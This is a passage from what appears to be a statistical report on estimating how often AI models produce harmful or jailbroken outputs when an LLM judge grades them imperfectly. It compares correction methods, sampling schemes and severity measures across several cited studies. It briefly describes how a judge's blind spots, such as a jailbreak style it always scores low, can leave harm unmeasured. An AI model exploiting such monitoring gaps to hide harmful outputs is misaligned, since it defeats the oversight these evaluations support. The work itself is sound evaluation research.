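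Errors in the gold labels can also look like errors by the judge. Reviewers did a blind recheck of the 84 outputs on which the evaluator and the first labeller disagreed, and they agreed with the evaluator on 18. The first labeller had marked five GPT-5.5 outputs as jailbreaks and the evaluator had flagged none of them, but the reviewers decided that none was a jailbreak. They didn't recheck outputs on which the evaluator and the labeller agreed, so this step could only make the evaluator look better.

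### Comparing two models

Changes in f0 are particularly awkward in comparisons, because an evaluator can easily mistake a difference in the judge's errors for a difference between the models. In the study from May 2026 that tested judges on exam answers, Fiedler measured J separately for two tested models:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
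| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Both judges did worse on Gemma 3's answers in every subject, although only the differences in biology are clearly too large to be due to chance. The judges were assessing whether reasoning led to the right answer, so these differences may not be the same size for judgments of harm.

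In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but its raw score from Mistral Large was 12.7 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen alone, the difference became −33.0 points, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. With the other judge, the difference was −11.5 points raw and −21.8 corrected. The raw differences already had the wrong sign, and the correction made the error larger. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the false-positive rate cancels out of the comparison, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. The division keeps the sign and magnifies any error in the raw difference, especially when the judge is weak and J is small.

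Fiedler suggests checking whether the confidence interval for the difference in J includes zero, but warns that passing this check isn't enough. In mathematics, the interval included zero for Mistral Large, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

J can also hide changes that matter. In engineering, Mistral Large had a specificity of 64% on Gemma 3 and 80% on Qwen. Its slightly higher sensitivity on Gemma 3 partly offset this difference, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. In the worked example, if sensitivity and the false-positive rate both rise by two points, J stays at 0.67 but the estimate rises from 5% to 8%.

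The same thing can make a safer model look more dangerous. Suppose model A has a true harmful-output rate of 5%, and the judge has its usual 3% false-positive rate on A's outputs. Model B has a true rate of 3%, but its writing style raises the judge's false-positive rate to 5%. Applying the same correction to both models at a cut of 4 gives estimated rates of 5.0% for A and 5.9% for B.

### Multiplying by precision

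Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both recommend a simpler correction. They multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, to remove the false flags. In one comparison of attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N sampling had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

But the correction doesn't account for the harmful outputs that the judge missed. The flagged share times the precision is the share of outputs that are both flagged and harmful, which equals sensitivity × θ. In the worked example with a cut at 4, the flagged share is 6.35% and the precision is 35/63.5, or 55%, so the corrected estimate is 3.5%, while the true rate is 5%. Dividing 3.5% by the sensitivity of 0.70 would give the true rate, but an evaluator who has labels only on flagged outputs can't estimate the sensitivity.

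In Gao's data, people rated 45% of the 596 outputs as harmful. The rates below follow from each judge's published precision and recall.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Raw rate | Raw rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.84 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 0.81 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.94 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.89 | 3% | 3% |

The correction works for the classifier, which misses almost nothing. It makes the other three estimates slightly worse, because they were already too low. Gao acknowledges that it doesn't fix low recall.

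Precision is also harder to transfer than sensitivity or specificity, because it depends on θ even when f1 and f0 stay the same. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of cases contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did. In the worked example, precision is 96% on a prompt set where half of the outputs are harmful. An evaluator who applied that figure to the set where 5% are harmful would lower the estimate only from 6.35% to 6.1%.

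Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, contrasts the stable-distribution assumption with covariate shift, under which the probability of each class given the features stays fixed while the frequency of the features changes. Using a precision figure from other data requires a version of covariate shift in which a flagged output is equally likely to be harmful in both sets. That would be reasonable if two prompt sets differed only in how often they produced flagged outputs. It fails when a developer makes a model safer, because a smaller share of flagged outputs is then harmful. If the true rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, the estimate based on the old precision falls from 3.5% to 2.6%, a drop of about a quarter, the same as in the raw count.

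### How physicists allow for imperfect simulations

Particle physicists have the same problem, because their simulations of signal and background are never exact. They check the simulations against control samples, which are real events selected so that nearly all come from one known process. To account for the remaining uncertainty, they add nuisance parameters to the model. These are unknown quantities that affect the distributions but aren't what the physicists want to measure, such as a small error in the detector's energy scale. The physicists fit them together with the parameter of interest and penalize values far from the control-sample estimates. The resulting error bar includes the systematic uncertainty, which doesn't shrink just because they collect more events of the same kind.

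Physicists can also design the observable to account for these uncertainties. In *An Optimal Observable Machine for reinterpretable measurements in high-energy physics*, Mohr, Quiroga Triviño and colleagues (2026) did this for a possible short-lived bound state of a top quark and its antiquark. They trained a neural network to minimise the expected total uncertainty on the size of the signal, including the effects of the nuisance parameters. In simulated collisions, this network had a slightly larger statistical uncertainty than one trained only to separate signal from background, but a smaller total uncertainty. It relied less on the estimated mass of the quark pair and more on the directions and momenta of electrons and muons, which are much less sensitive to errors in measured jet energies.

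Mohr and colleagues also had a problem that evaluators will recognise. Their correction for detector effects came almost entirely from background events, which outnumbered signal events by more than 100 to 1, so it fitted the background well but the signal badly. A penalty during training reduced this bias but also lowered precision somewhat, so they chose a moderate penalty.

The same idea works for score weights, within limits. Suppose an evaluator expects f0 to drift in either direction along the "general rise in scores" in the earlier table, by an unknown amount that is typically as large as the change shown there. Adding the error from this drift to the sampling error gives a total error of 3.25 points for the optimal weight and 3.06 for the cut at 4. The weights with the smallest total error, scaled so that a score of 1 has weight 0 and a score of 5 has weight 1, are (0, −0.40, −0.43,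 0.28, 1). Scores of 2 and 3 now lower the estimated harm rate, because an excess of them suggests that the judge is scoring everything higher. The sampling error rises from 1.09 to 1.80 points, but the total error falls to 2.05.

This helps only if the evaluator has guessed the right kind of drift. If some 3s become 4s instead, the new weights give an estimate of 8.1%, while the ordinary optimal weight gives 6.5%. Physicists usually know which parts of the detector or the theory might be wrong and roughly by how much, but evaluators don't yet have comparable knowledge about judges.

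### Control samples for judges

A control sample for a judge would consist of outputs whose class is known in advance. An evaluator can create the harmful ones by planting the harm. The clinical study, for example, inserted known faults into records of AI systems' actions and checked which ones the judges caught. This method measures sensitivity only to faults that someone thought to plant, and real ones may be subtler.

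Harmless outputs could come from a model that almost never complies with harmful requests. If θ is practically zero, the flagged share is the false-positive rate, and a small audit is enough to confirm that the outputs are harmless. Timm and colleagues' random samples of 100 outputs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come close to this. After the second review, neither sample contained a jailbreak, and the evaluator had flagged none of the Claude outputs and two of the GPT-5.5 outputs. But a robust model mostly refuses, so its outputs contain few of the near misses that cause false flags on weaker models. The tested model's own replies to ordinary requests could also serve as harmless outputs. They would capture its style but contain even fewer near misses.

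Judges' error rates could also serve as nuisance parameters. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) fits the failure rate together with the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, and restricts both of the judge's rates to plausible ranges, as Feng and colleagues did in their test. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't divide the outputs into groups. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and fits separate rates for each group lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The ranges come from labels on the tested model's own outputs, so they don't have to allow for differences between models.

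With transferred labels, the error interval would have to include how much the judge's error rates vary between models, and the natural way to estimate this is from models whose outputs people have already labelled. Suppose that a judge's false-positive rate has varied between 2% and 5% on earlier models. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a flagged share of 6.35%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from 2.1% to 6.4%. Judging more outputs would not narrow this range. Most evaluators would find it uncomfortably wide, but it probably reflects what transferred labels can support more fairly than 5% give or take 2.3 percentage points.

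### What the score histogram can reveal

Graded scores allow a check that needs no new labels. If f1 and f0 are right, some value of θ should reproduce the share of outputs at every score level, apart from random variation. The evaluator finds the best-fitting θ and uses a chi-squared test to see whether the remaining differences are too large for chance. As a rougher check, the evaluator can calculate the corrected rate at every possible cut and see whether the results agree. When some 3s become 4s, the cut at 4 gives 7.8% while the cuts at 3 and 5 both give 5.0%, a clear sign that f1 or f0 is wrong. This check isn't possible with a judge that answers only yes or no, because some θ nearly always fits a single flagged share exactly. This is a good reason to keep the graded scores even when the published figure is a count.

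The test can miss changes that matter. With 1,000 outputs, f1 and f0 known exactly and a 5% false-alarm rate, it detects the change from 3s to 4s about 90% of the time. It detects the general rise in scores only 20% of the time, although that change biases the optimal weight twice as much. With 10,000 outputs, it detects the general rise 98% of the time. When f1 and f0 are estimated from a hundred labels each, the test must also allow for errors in the labelled shares, so it is weaker than these figures suggest.

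Some changes can't be detected from the scores at any sample size. Suppose the judge starts to score 3% of harmless outputs exactly as it scores harmful ones. The new histogram is then identical to the one that a true rate of 7.85% would produce under the old distributions, so every cut and every soft weight gives 7.85%, and the fit is perfect. Near misses that sound like real help could easily have this effect. No reweighting of the scores can distinguish this change from a real increase in harm, so someone has to read and label some of the tested model's outputs.

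## What changes when the tested model's own outputs are labelled?

If people label a random sample of the tested model's own outputs, the evaluator can estimate the harmful-output rate directly from those labels. The sample also gives the judge's average error on this model and these prompts, so the evaluator no longer needs the stable-distribution assumption. The judge's only remaining use is to make the estimate more precise. In the worked example, the estimate from 200 random labels has a standard error of 1.54 points without the judge, 1.30 with a threshold at 4, and 1.27 with soft weights.

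### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few labels with many machine predictions. For a harmful-output rate it has four steps:

1. Choose a function g that turns each judge score into a number, such as 1 for a score of 4 or 5 and 0 for anything lower.
2. Average g over all N judged outputs.
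3. Draw m of those outputs at random and have people label them, with Y = 1 for harmful and Y = 0 for harmless.
4. Average the error Y − g over the m labelled outputs and add it to the first average.

estimate of θ = (average of g over all N outputs) + (average of Y − g over the m labelled outputs)

In the worked example, the cut at 4 flags 6.35% of the 1,000 outputs. On average, a random sample of 200 contains 10 harmful outputs and 12.7 flagged outputs, so the average error is (10 − 12.7)/200, or −1.35 percentage points. Adding this to 6.35% gives 5%.

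The estimate is unbiased for any g. Because the sample is random, g has the same expected value in the sample as in the full set. The estimate adds one and subtracts the other, so they cancel in expectation and leave θ. Even if the judge scored outputs at random, the estimates would still average 5%, though they would vary more. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore need no assumptions about the system that makes the predictions.

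This also corrects for the change that no reweighting of the scores could detect, in which the judge scores 3% of harmless outputs exactly as it scores harmful ones. That change raised every estimate based on the old distributions to 7.85%. With on-target labels, soft weights calculated from the old distributions average 6.1%, the labelled errors average −1.1 points, and the estimate is again 5%. The only drawback is that the standard error rises from 1.27 to 1.37 points.

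The argument requires g to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. If an evaluator trains g on the same labels used to measure its errors, g will fit those labels better than it fits the other outputs, and the measured errors will be too small. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, address this by training the function on most of the labels, measuring its errors on the rest, and repeating until every label has been used for both. They found this consistently more powerful than setting aside one fixed part of the labels for training.

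### The best function of the score

For independent outputs, the variance of the estimate is

θ(1 − θ)/N + (1/m − 1/N) × Var(Y − g)

The first term is the variance the estimate would have if people labelled all N outputs. The second is the extra variance from labelling only m of them, which depends on how closely g follows the labels.

*PPI++* (2023) points out that a poor g can make the estimate worse than using the labels alone. The cut at 3 wrongly flags 8% of harmless outputs, and with 200 labels it gives a standard error of 1.90 points, compared with 1.54 without the judge. *PPI++* remedies this by multiplying g by a tuning factor λ. With λ = 0, the method ignores the judge. The best value is Cov(Y, g)/Var(g), which is 0.35 for the cut at 3 and lowers its standard error to 1.36 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any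 fixed λ, and that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no larger than that of the labels alone.

Tuning only rescales g, and a different function might do better. To find the best one, split the error into two parts with the help of r, the probability of harm given the score:

Y − g = (Y − r) + (r − g)

At every score, Y − r averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with anything calculated from the score. The variances therefore add:

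Var(Y − g) = Var(Y − r) + Var(r − g)

The evaluator can't reduce the first part without a better judge. The second part disappears when g equals r, give or take a constant.

So the best function is the probability of harm, which is also the physicists' optimal weight. The physicists' estimator converts the average weight into a rate using assumed class means μ1 and μ0, and errors in those means bias the result. Here the evaluator instead corrects the average using the errors measured on the labelled outputs, so a wrong r makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The scale of the weights now matters, because the evaluator subtracts them from labels of 0 and 1.

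In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues derive the same function from the statistical theory of efficient estimation and show that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. They also show that for a yes/no judge, tuning λ is enough to reach this minimum variance. With the cut at 4, for example, a flagged output is harmful with probability 0.55 and an unflagged one with probability 0.016. The best λ is exactly the difference, 0.535, so a well-tuned threshold is equivalent to a soft weight with two levels.

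### Two hundred labels in the worked example

People label 200 of the 1,000 judged outputs at random. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Function of the score | Without tuning | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Cut at 4 | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| Raw score, rescaled to 0–1 | 1.49 | 1.31 |
| Cut at 3 | 1.90 | 1.36 |
| Cut at 5 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| Cut at 2 | 2.60 | 1.45 |
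| Labels alone | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Once the evaluator has tuned λ, the choice between soft weights and a reasonable cut hardly matters. Ten more labels would make up the difference between the cut at 4 and the optimal weight. Judging more outputs doesn't help much, because nearly nine tenths of the remaining variance comes from the small number of labels. With an unlimited number of judged outputs, the two standard errors would still be 1.20 and 1.23 points.

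Even that small advantage assumes that the evaluator knows r. If the evaluator instead estimates r from the same 200 labels, as the share of harmful outputs at each score, the errors on the labelled outputs average exactly zero. The estimate is then an average of the five shares, weighted by how often each score occurs among all 1,000 outputs. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. It is unbiased as long as every score level contains at least one label, so the sample doesn't need to be split. But only about six or seven labels fall at each of the top two levels, and the noise in those shares raises the standard error to about 1.33 points. Using only two levels, above and below the cut at 4, gives about 1.32, so soft weights are no better than a threshold with 200 labels.

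On-target labels are also far more informative than transferred ones. With 200 transferred labels, the best standard error was 2.10 points, even though the distributions were perfectly stable. Reaching 1.25 points took about 2,000 transferred labels (100 harmful and 1,900 harmless). Transferred labels show only how the judge scores each class, not how often the tested model produces harmful outputs. Labels on a random sample of the model's own outputs also show how many of them are harmful, which is the most useful information they provide.

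### Rogan–Gladen with the same labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction ignores that fact. It uses the 200 labels only to estimate sensitivity, from about ten harmful outputs, and specificity, from about 190 harmless ones. With the cut at 4 and the other 800 outputs as the judged set, its standard error is 2.43 points. The evaluator would get a more precise estimate by discarding the judge and reporting the share of the 200 outputs labelled harmful.

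Chen and colleagues prove a general ordering for large samples. The efficient estimator, maximum likelihood and tuned prediction-powered inference are equally precise. The untuned version is less precise than these, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of all unless the judge is perfect. (Their untuned version averages g over the unlabelled outputs only, which makes it somewhat noisier than the one in the table. After tuning, the two are the same.)

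They checked this in simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which 20, 100 or 200 had labels on average. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, intervals from the efficient and tuned methods were typically 35% to 55% narrower than untuned ones. At 60% each, where J is 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the efficient ones. With 20 labels, Rogan–Gladen estimates were noticeably biased. The simulations don't cover harm rates of a few per cent, but the formulas do, and the methods rank in the same order in the worked example.

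In another simulation, the judge gave each item a score of 1, 2 or 3, and the true outcome was a continuous quantity whose average differed between the scores. When those averages were 1, 2 and 3, using the raw score worked as well as learning an average for each level. As the researchers raised the third average towards 9, intervals based on the raw score or a straight line became wider than those based on learned averages. At 9, the best straight line misses the three averages by 1, 2 and 1, which triples the variance that the score leaves unexplained. Intervals from all the corrected methods still contained the true value as often as intended. The spacing of the score levels therefore affects only precision, and it matters when the top score means something very different from the one below it. For the judge in the worked example, using the raw score loses only 0.04 points of precision.

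Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. They used a random 10% of the votes as labels, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the comparisons, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The efficient, tuned and maximum-likelihood methods gave 90% intervals with average widths of 0.27 to 0.30, for a win rate between 0 and 1. Untuned intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which gives almost no information. In some cases, none of the intervals around the judge's raw win rate contained the true win rate.

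This is strong evidence against using Rogan–Gladen with on-target labels, but weak evidence that the judges were useful. An ordinary 90% interval from 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, no wider than the best intervals in the study. The judges' J values were between 0.14 and 0.46. When the win rate is near one half, the best judge could add only as much precision as about 25% more votes would, and the worst only as much as about 2% more.

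### Labels from another model reverse the order

The ordering holds because the labels are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Suppose instead that the labelled outputs come from an earlier version of the tested model with a harmful-output rate of 10%, and that the judge scores harmful and harmless outputs exactly as before. With soft weights built for a rate of 5%, the labelled errors average +3.0 points, so the prediction-powered estimate is 8.0% when the true rate is 5%. Rogan–Gladen still averages about 5%.

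Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the average error depends on the share of harmful outputs in the labelled set. An evaluator whose only labels are transferred should therefore use Rogan–Gladen or the physicists' estimator and accept the risk that the distributions have changed. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work.

An evaluator with on-target labels might also know something about the judge from earlier evaluations. Shen and colleagues, who fit θ together with the judge's two error rates, calculate how much such knowledge helps. By their formulas, knowing sensitivity and specificity exactly would lower the standard error in the worked example from 1.30 to 0.99 points with the cut at 4. But each point of error in the assumed false-positive rate biases the estimate by about 0.84 points, so the evaluator would do better without the assumption if it is off by more than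 one point. It would be hard to stay within that margin for a judge whose false-positive rate has varied between 2% and 5% on earlier models.

### Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence

Shen and colleagues avoid this risk by using the on-target labels to set plausible ranges for the error rates. They tested the method on three human-labelled collections. With SafeRLHF, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, gave unsafe answers. With the other two, one of toxic comments and one of tweets, they estimated how often a small language model misclassified the text.

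The version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence uses graded information as well as the yes/no verdict. With three groups of equal size, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when labels were scarce. Achieving a 30% reduction through labelling alone would take about 43% more labels.

That is much more than the gain from soft weights in the worked example, where they reduce the variance by less than 5%. Part of the reason is that the researchers also used the confidence scores to decide what people should label, assigning more labels to groups where the judge was less certain. When they divided the labels in proportion to group size instead, the advantage was still clear on SafeRLHF but small on the toxic comments. The results show that graded information can help, but not that better weights are the main reason.

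Their simulations of an ungrouped version used 10,000 judged outputs, a true failure rate of 50% and a judge that was right 90% of the time. The estimates had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points with 25 labels, 4.3 with 50 and 3.1 with 100. Labels alone would have given 10, 7.1 and 5 points. Adding the judge reduced the error more than doubling the number of labels would have, but even with the judge, it took four times as many labels to roughly halve the error.

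### How many labels can a judge save?

With an unlimited number of judged outputs, each gold label is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge, where ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can exceed this factor with a yes/no judge and randomly chosen labels, unless it models how the errors depend on the prompt. In the worked example, the factor is 1.56 for the cut at 4 and 1.66 for soft weights.

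Their main theorem is that if a judge agrees with the gold labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half. Such a judge can reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most half.

For harmful outputs, "success" means a harmless output, so a model with a 5% harmful-output rate succeeds 95% of the time. The theorem applies to any judge that is wrong on at least 5% of the outputs. Such a judge makes at least as many errors as there are harmful outputs. Its errors are misses and false flags, and the harmful outputs are misses and hits, so it has at least as many false flags as hits. Its precision is therefore at most 50%. The squared correlation can be written as

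ρ² = (precision − θ)/(1 − θ) × (sensitivity − flagged share)/(1 − flagged share)

For any judge better than chance, the first factor is at most the precision and the second is at most 1, so ρ² can't exceed the precision. If most of a judge's flags are wrong, using it can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The counts that Wan and colleagues published for 1,040 jailbreak outputs, 48 of them harmful, show what this means for real evaluators.

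| Evaluator | Precision | ρ² | Most that one label can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 69% | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| Keyword matching | 60% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 82% | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 22% | 0.04 | 1.04 |

These figures are rough because so few outputs were harmful. Llama Guard 3 exceeds the factor of two, which is consistent with the theorem because it was wrong on only 2.2% of the outputs, while 4.6% were harmful. OpenAI Moderation would save almost no labelling.

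Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor on two benchmarks of ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it stayed below two except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between chatbot answers, it never reached two. They then replaced the yes/no verdict on MMLU with the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to the tested model's answer. This graded score saved more labels in every case, but the factor stayed below two for the stronger model, Claude 3.5, and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. They also proved a version of the limit for graded scores, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

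The limit is looser when judging is easier than the task itself: if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the tested model, its scores can multiply the value of each label by at most 2/ε. Recognising harmful content in a finished answer may well be easier than withstanding every attack that could produce it, so safety judges have a better chance than exam graders of beating the factor of two. But as models become safer, it gets harder for a judge to make fewer mistakes than they do. At a harmful-output rate of 1%, the judge in the worked example has a precision of only 19% with a threshold of 4, and each label combined with its scores is worth at most 1.14 labels used alone, or 1.18 with soft weights.

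### Labelling more of the suspicious outputs

When harm is rare, most labels in a random sample go to harmless outputs. At a rate of 1%, 200 random outputs contain two harmful ones on average, and 13% of the time they contain none. Methods that must estimate the judge's sensitivity from so few harmful outputs can fail badly. Shen and colleagues tested their constrained method at a true rate of 1%, with 100 labels and a judge that was right 99% of the time. Its root-mean-square error was 7.7 percentage points, whereas the plain share of harmful labels would have had an error of about 1 point. The method's average estimate was only 1.8%, so a few very inaccurate estimates presumably caused most of the error.

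The evaluator can instead label high-scoring outputs more often and correct for it. Each output gets a probability π of being labelled, which depends on its score, and each labelled error counts 1/π times:

estimate of θ = (average of g over all N outputs) + (1/N) × (sum of (Y − g)/π over the labelled outputs)

If people label one in ten of the outputs that the judge scored 1, each labelled output counts as ten in the estimate. The estimate is unbiased as long as π, the probability that an output is chosen for labelling, is known and above zero for every output.

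The best labelling probabilities are proportional to √(r(1 − r)), the standard deviation of the label at a given score. Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934 for dividing a survey sample between groups. With 200 labels in the worked example, people would read 10% of the outputs scored 1, 34% of the 2s, 59% of the 3s, 85% of the 4s and 80% of the 5s. The share is highest for the 4s because a score of 4 leaves the most uncertainty about the label. The labelled set then contains about 35 harmful outputs instead of 10.

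| Method with 200 labels | Standard error at θ = 5% | At θ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, labels alone | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Random sample with cut at 4 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| Random sample with soft weights | 1.27 | 0.66 |
| Score-guided sample with soft weights | 0.93 | 0.41 |

The score-guided figures assume that the evaluator has a good idea of r when choosing the probabilities. A poor guess would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

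Choosing well which outputs to label improves precision about ten times as much as replacing the cut at 4 with soft weights. Graded scores are also most useful for making this choice. At a rate of 5%, the best division of the labels would give a standard error of 1.13 points if the evaluator knew only whether each output was above or below the cut at 4, compared with 0.93 points if the evaluator knew which of the five levels it received. Using all five levels therefore reduces the variance by about a third.

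Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of views on the site that go to content violating a given policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. The estimate divides by that chance, so the risk scores affect which items get labelled but not what counts as a violation. In a year of production, violations made up 6 to 11 times as much of the sample as they did when selection depended on views alone. A worse risk model should mainly widen the intervals rather than bias the estimate. Whenever the team replaces the model, it checks this by comparing the estimates from the old and new scores.

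Pinterest's labels come from a language model, though, and it uses human labels mainly to check that model. On those checks the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers'. That may not be accurate enough for rare violations. If 0.5% of views were violations and the model caught them all but also wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless views, the measured rate would be about twice the true one. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, but in production they prefer to keep the metric simple and monitor the error rates.

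### Harmful outputs with low scores

Score-guided sampling is weakest where the judge is confidently wrong. In the worked example, 2.5 of the 50 harmful outputs have a score of 1, as do 760 harmless ones. Suppose people label only 1% of the outputs at that level. About 97% of the time they find no harmful ones, and the estimate looks precise. The rest of the time they find one, which then stands for 100 outputs and raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. The estimate is right on average, but this level alone contributes a standard error of about 1.6 points, more than the total standard error of a random sample. The calculated interval usually won't reflect this error, because most samples contain no harmful output with a score of 1.

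Dobi and colleagues saw a version of this problem in production, where a few items with large weights could swing the daily estimate when violations were very rare. They add a small constant ε to the risk score so that every item has some chance of selection, and they report an effective sample size that falls when the weights are uneven. But a tiny constant guarantees only that the estimate is unbiased, not that it is stable. Their simulation can't show how serious the problem is, because it draws scores for violating items from a distribution in which only about three in a million fall below 0.1. Real judges miss far more than that, as in Wan and colleagues' study, where the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of 48 harmful outputs.

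If low-scoring outputs can never be selected for labelling, the estimate covers only the harm that the judge can already detect. A new style of jailbreak that the judge always scores as 1 would then leave the reported rate unchanged, however many harmful outputs it produced.

One safeguard is to choose half of the outputs for labelling at random and the other half by score. In the worked example, this raises the standard error from 0.93 to 0.99 points, still well below the 1.27 points of a fully random sample. People then read about 15% of the outputs with a score of 1. If a new attack produced 20 harmful outputs at that score, they would find about three of them, and the chance of missing all 20 would be about 4%.

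## What is being estimated when harm comes in degrees?

Physicists can assume that a collision either came from the signal process or did not, even when nobody can tell which from the traces. AI outputs often don't divide into harmful and harmless in this way. Human raters grade harm on scales too, and a harmful class exists only once someone chooses a cutoff. So the evaluator first has to decide which quantity to estimate, because the right weights depend on it.

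### Severity and confidence

A score of 3 out of 5 can mean that an output is certainly harmful but only moderately so, or that the judge can't tell whether it is very harmful or harmless. Both meanings occur in practice. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had people rate responses from 1 to 5, where 3 meant noticeable but manageable harm. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) instructed annotators to put cases on the border between safe and unsafe in a middle "suspicious" region, so a middle score there indicated doubt.

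Suppose a judge gives 100 outputs a score of 3, and people then grade their severity from 1 to 5. In one case, people give all 100 a 3. In the other, they give 50 a 5 and 50 a 1. The table shows how much each of these outputs should count on average. The last row uses an invented harm function that assigns damage of 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to grades 1 to 5.

| Quantity to estimate | Moderate and certain | Severe but uncertain |
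|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs graded 3 or above | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of outputs graded 4 or above | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean severity, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected damage | 10 | 500 |

Only mean severity gives the moderate and uncertain outputs the same weight. A threshold of 3 gives the moderate outputs more weight, and a threshold of 4 gives them none. Under this harm function, the uncertain outputs get 50 times as much weight as the moderate ones.

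### Three possible targets

Let S be the grade that a careful human rater would give an output. An evaluator could estimate any of these:

- the share above a severity line c: P(S ≥ c)
- the mean severity: Σ k × P(S = k), summed over the grades k
- the expected damage: Σ h(k) × P(S = k), where h(k) is the damage assigned to grade k

The first two are special cases of the third. A severity line treats every grade above it as equally bad, and the mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Evaluators who report either one have therefore implicitly chosen a harm function.

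The choice can change which model looks safer. Ford and colleagues collected 82,256 ratings of responses to 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images. The figures below follow from their published counts and the invented harm function above.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 2 or above | 19.2% | 26.6% | 19.1% |
| Rated 3 or above | 15.2% | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| Mean rating | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
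| Expected damage | 57 | 19 | 19 |

Ford and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, at rates of 0.27 and 0.19. Those rates match the shares of outputs rated 2 or above. With a threshold of 3, the order reverses, and GPT-4o also has the higher mean rating and about three times the expected damage. Different people rated the two models, so the 0.03 gap in mean rating is too small to support any conclusion about them. The same people rated both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a threshold of 2, GPT-5 looks clearly worse than Claude, but their expected damage is almost equal.

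Expected damage is probably closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate. For GPT-5, about three quarters of it comes from the 1.4% of ratings in the top grade. With 1,000 independent outputs, graded without error and distributed like GPT-5's ratings, the relative standard error would be about 20% for expected damage and 5% for the share rated 2 or above. The evaluator would also have to justify the harm function, which a judge can't supply. Nguyen and colleagues note that existing work on harm scoring does not establish that an automated score measures realised harm.

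### Low variance is a different goal from measuring severity

A variance-minimising weight does not measure severity. In the worked example, the optimal weight for a score of 3 is only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most outputs with that score are harmless, but the harmful ones may be as bad as any that score 5.

If the harmful-output rate were 50% instead of 5%, the weight for a score of 3 would rise to 0.75, although the outputs would be no worse. The weights designed to withstand a general rise in scores were negative for scores of 2 and 3, which would mean that mildly harmful outputs make a model safer if the weights measured severity.

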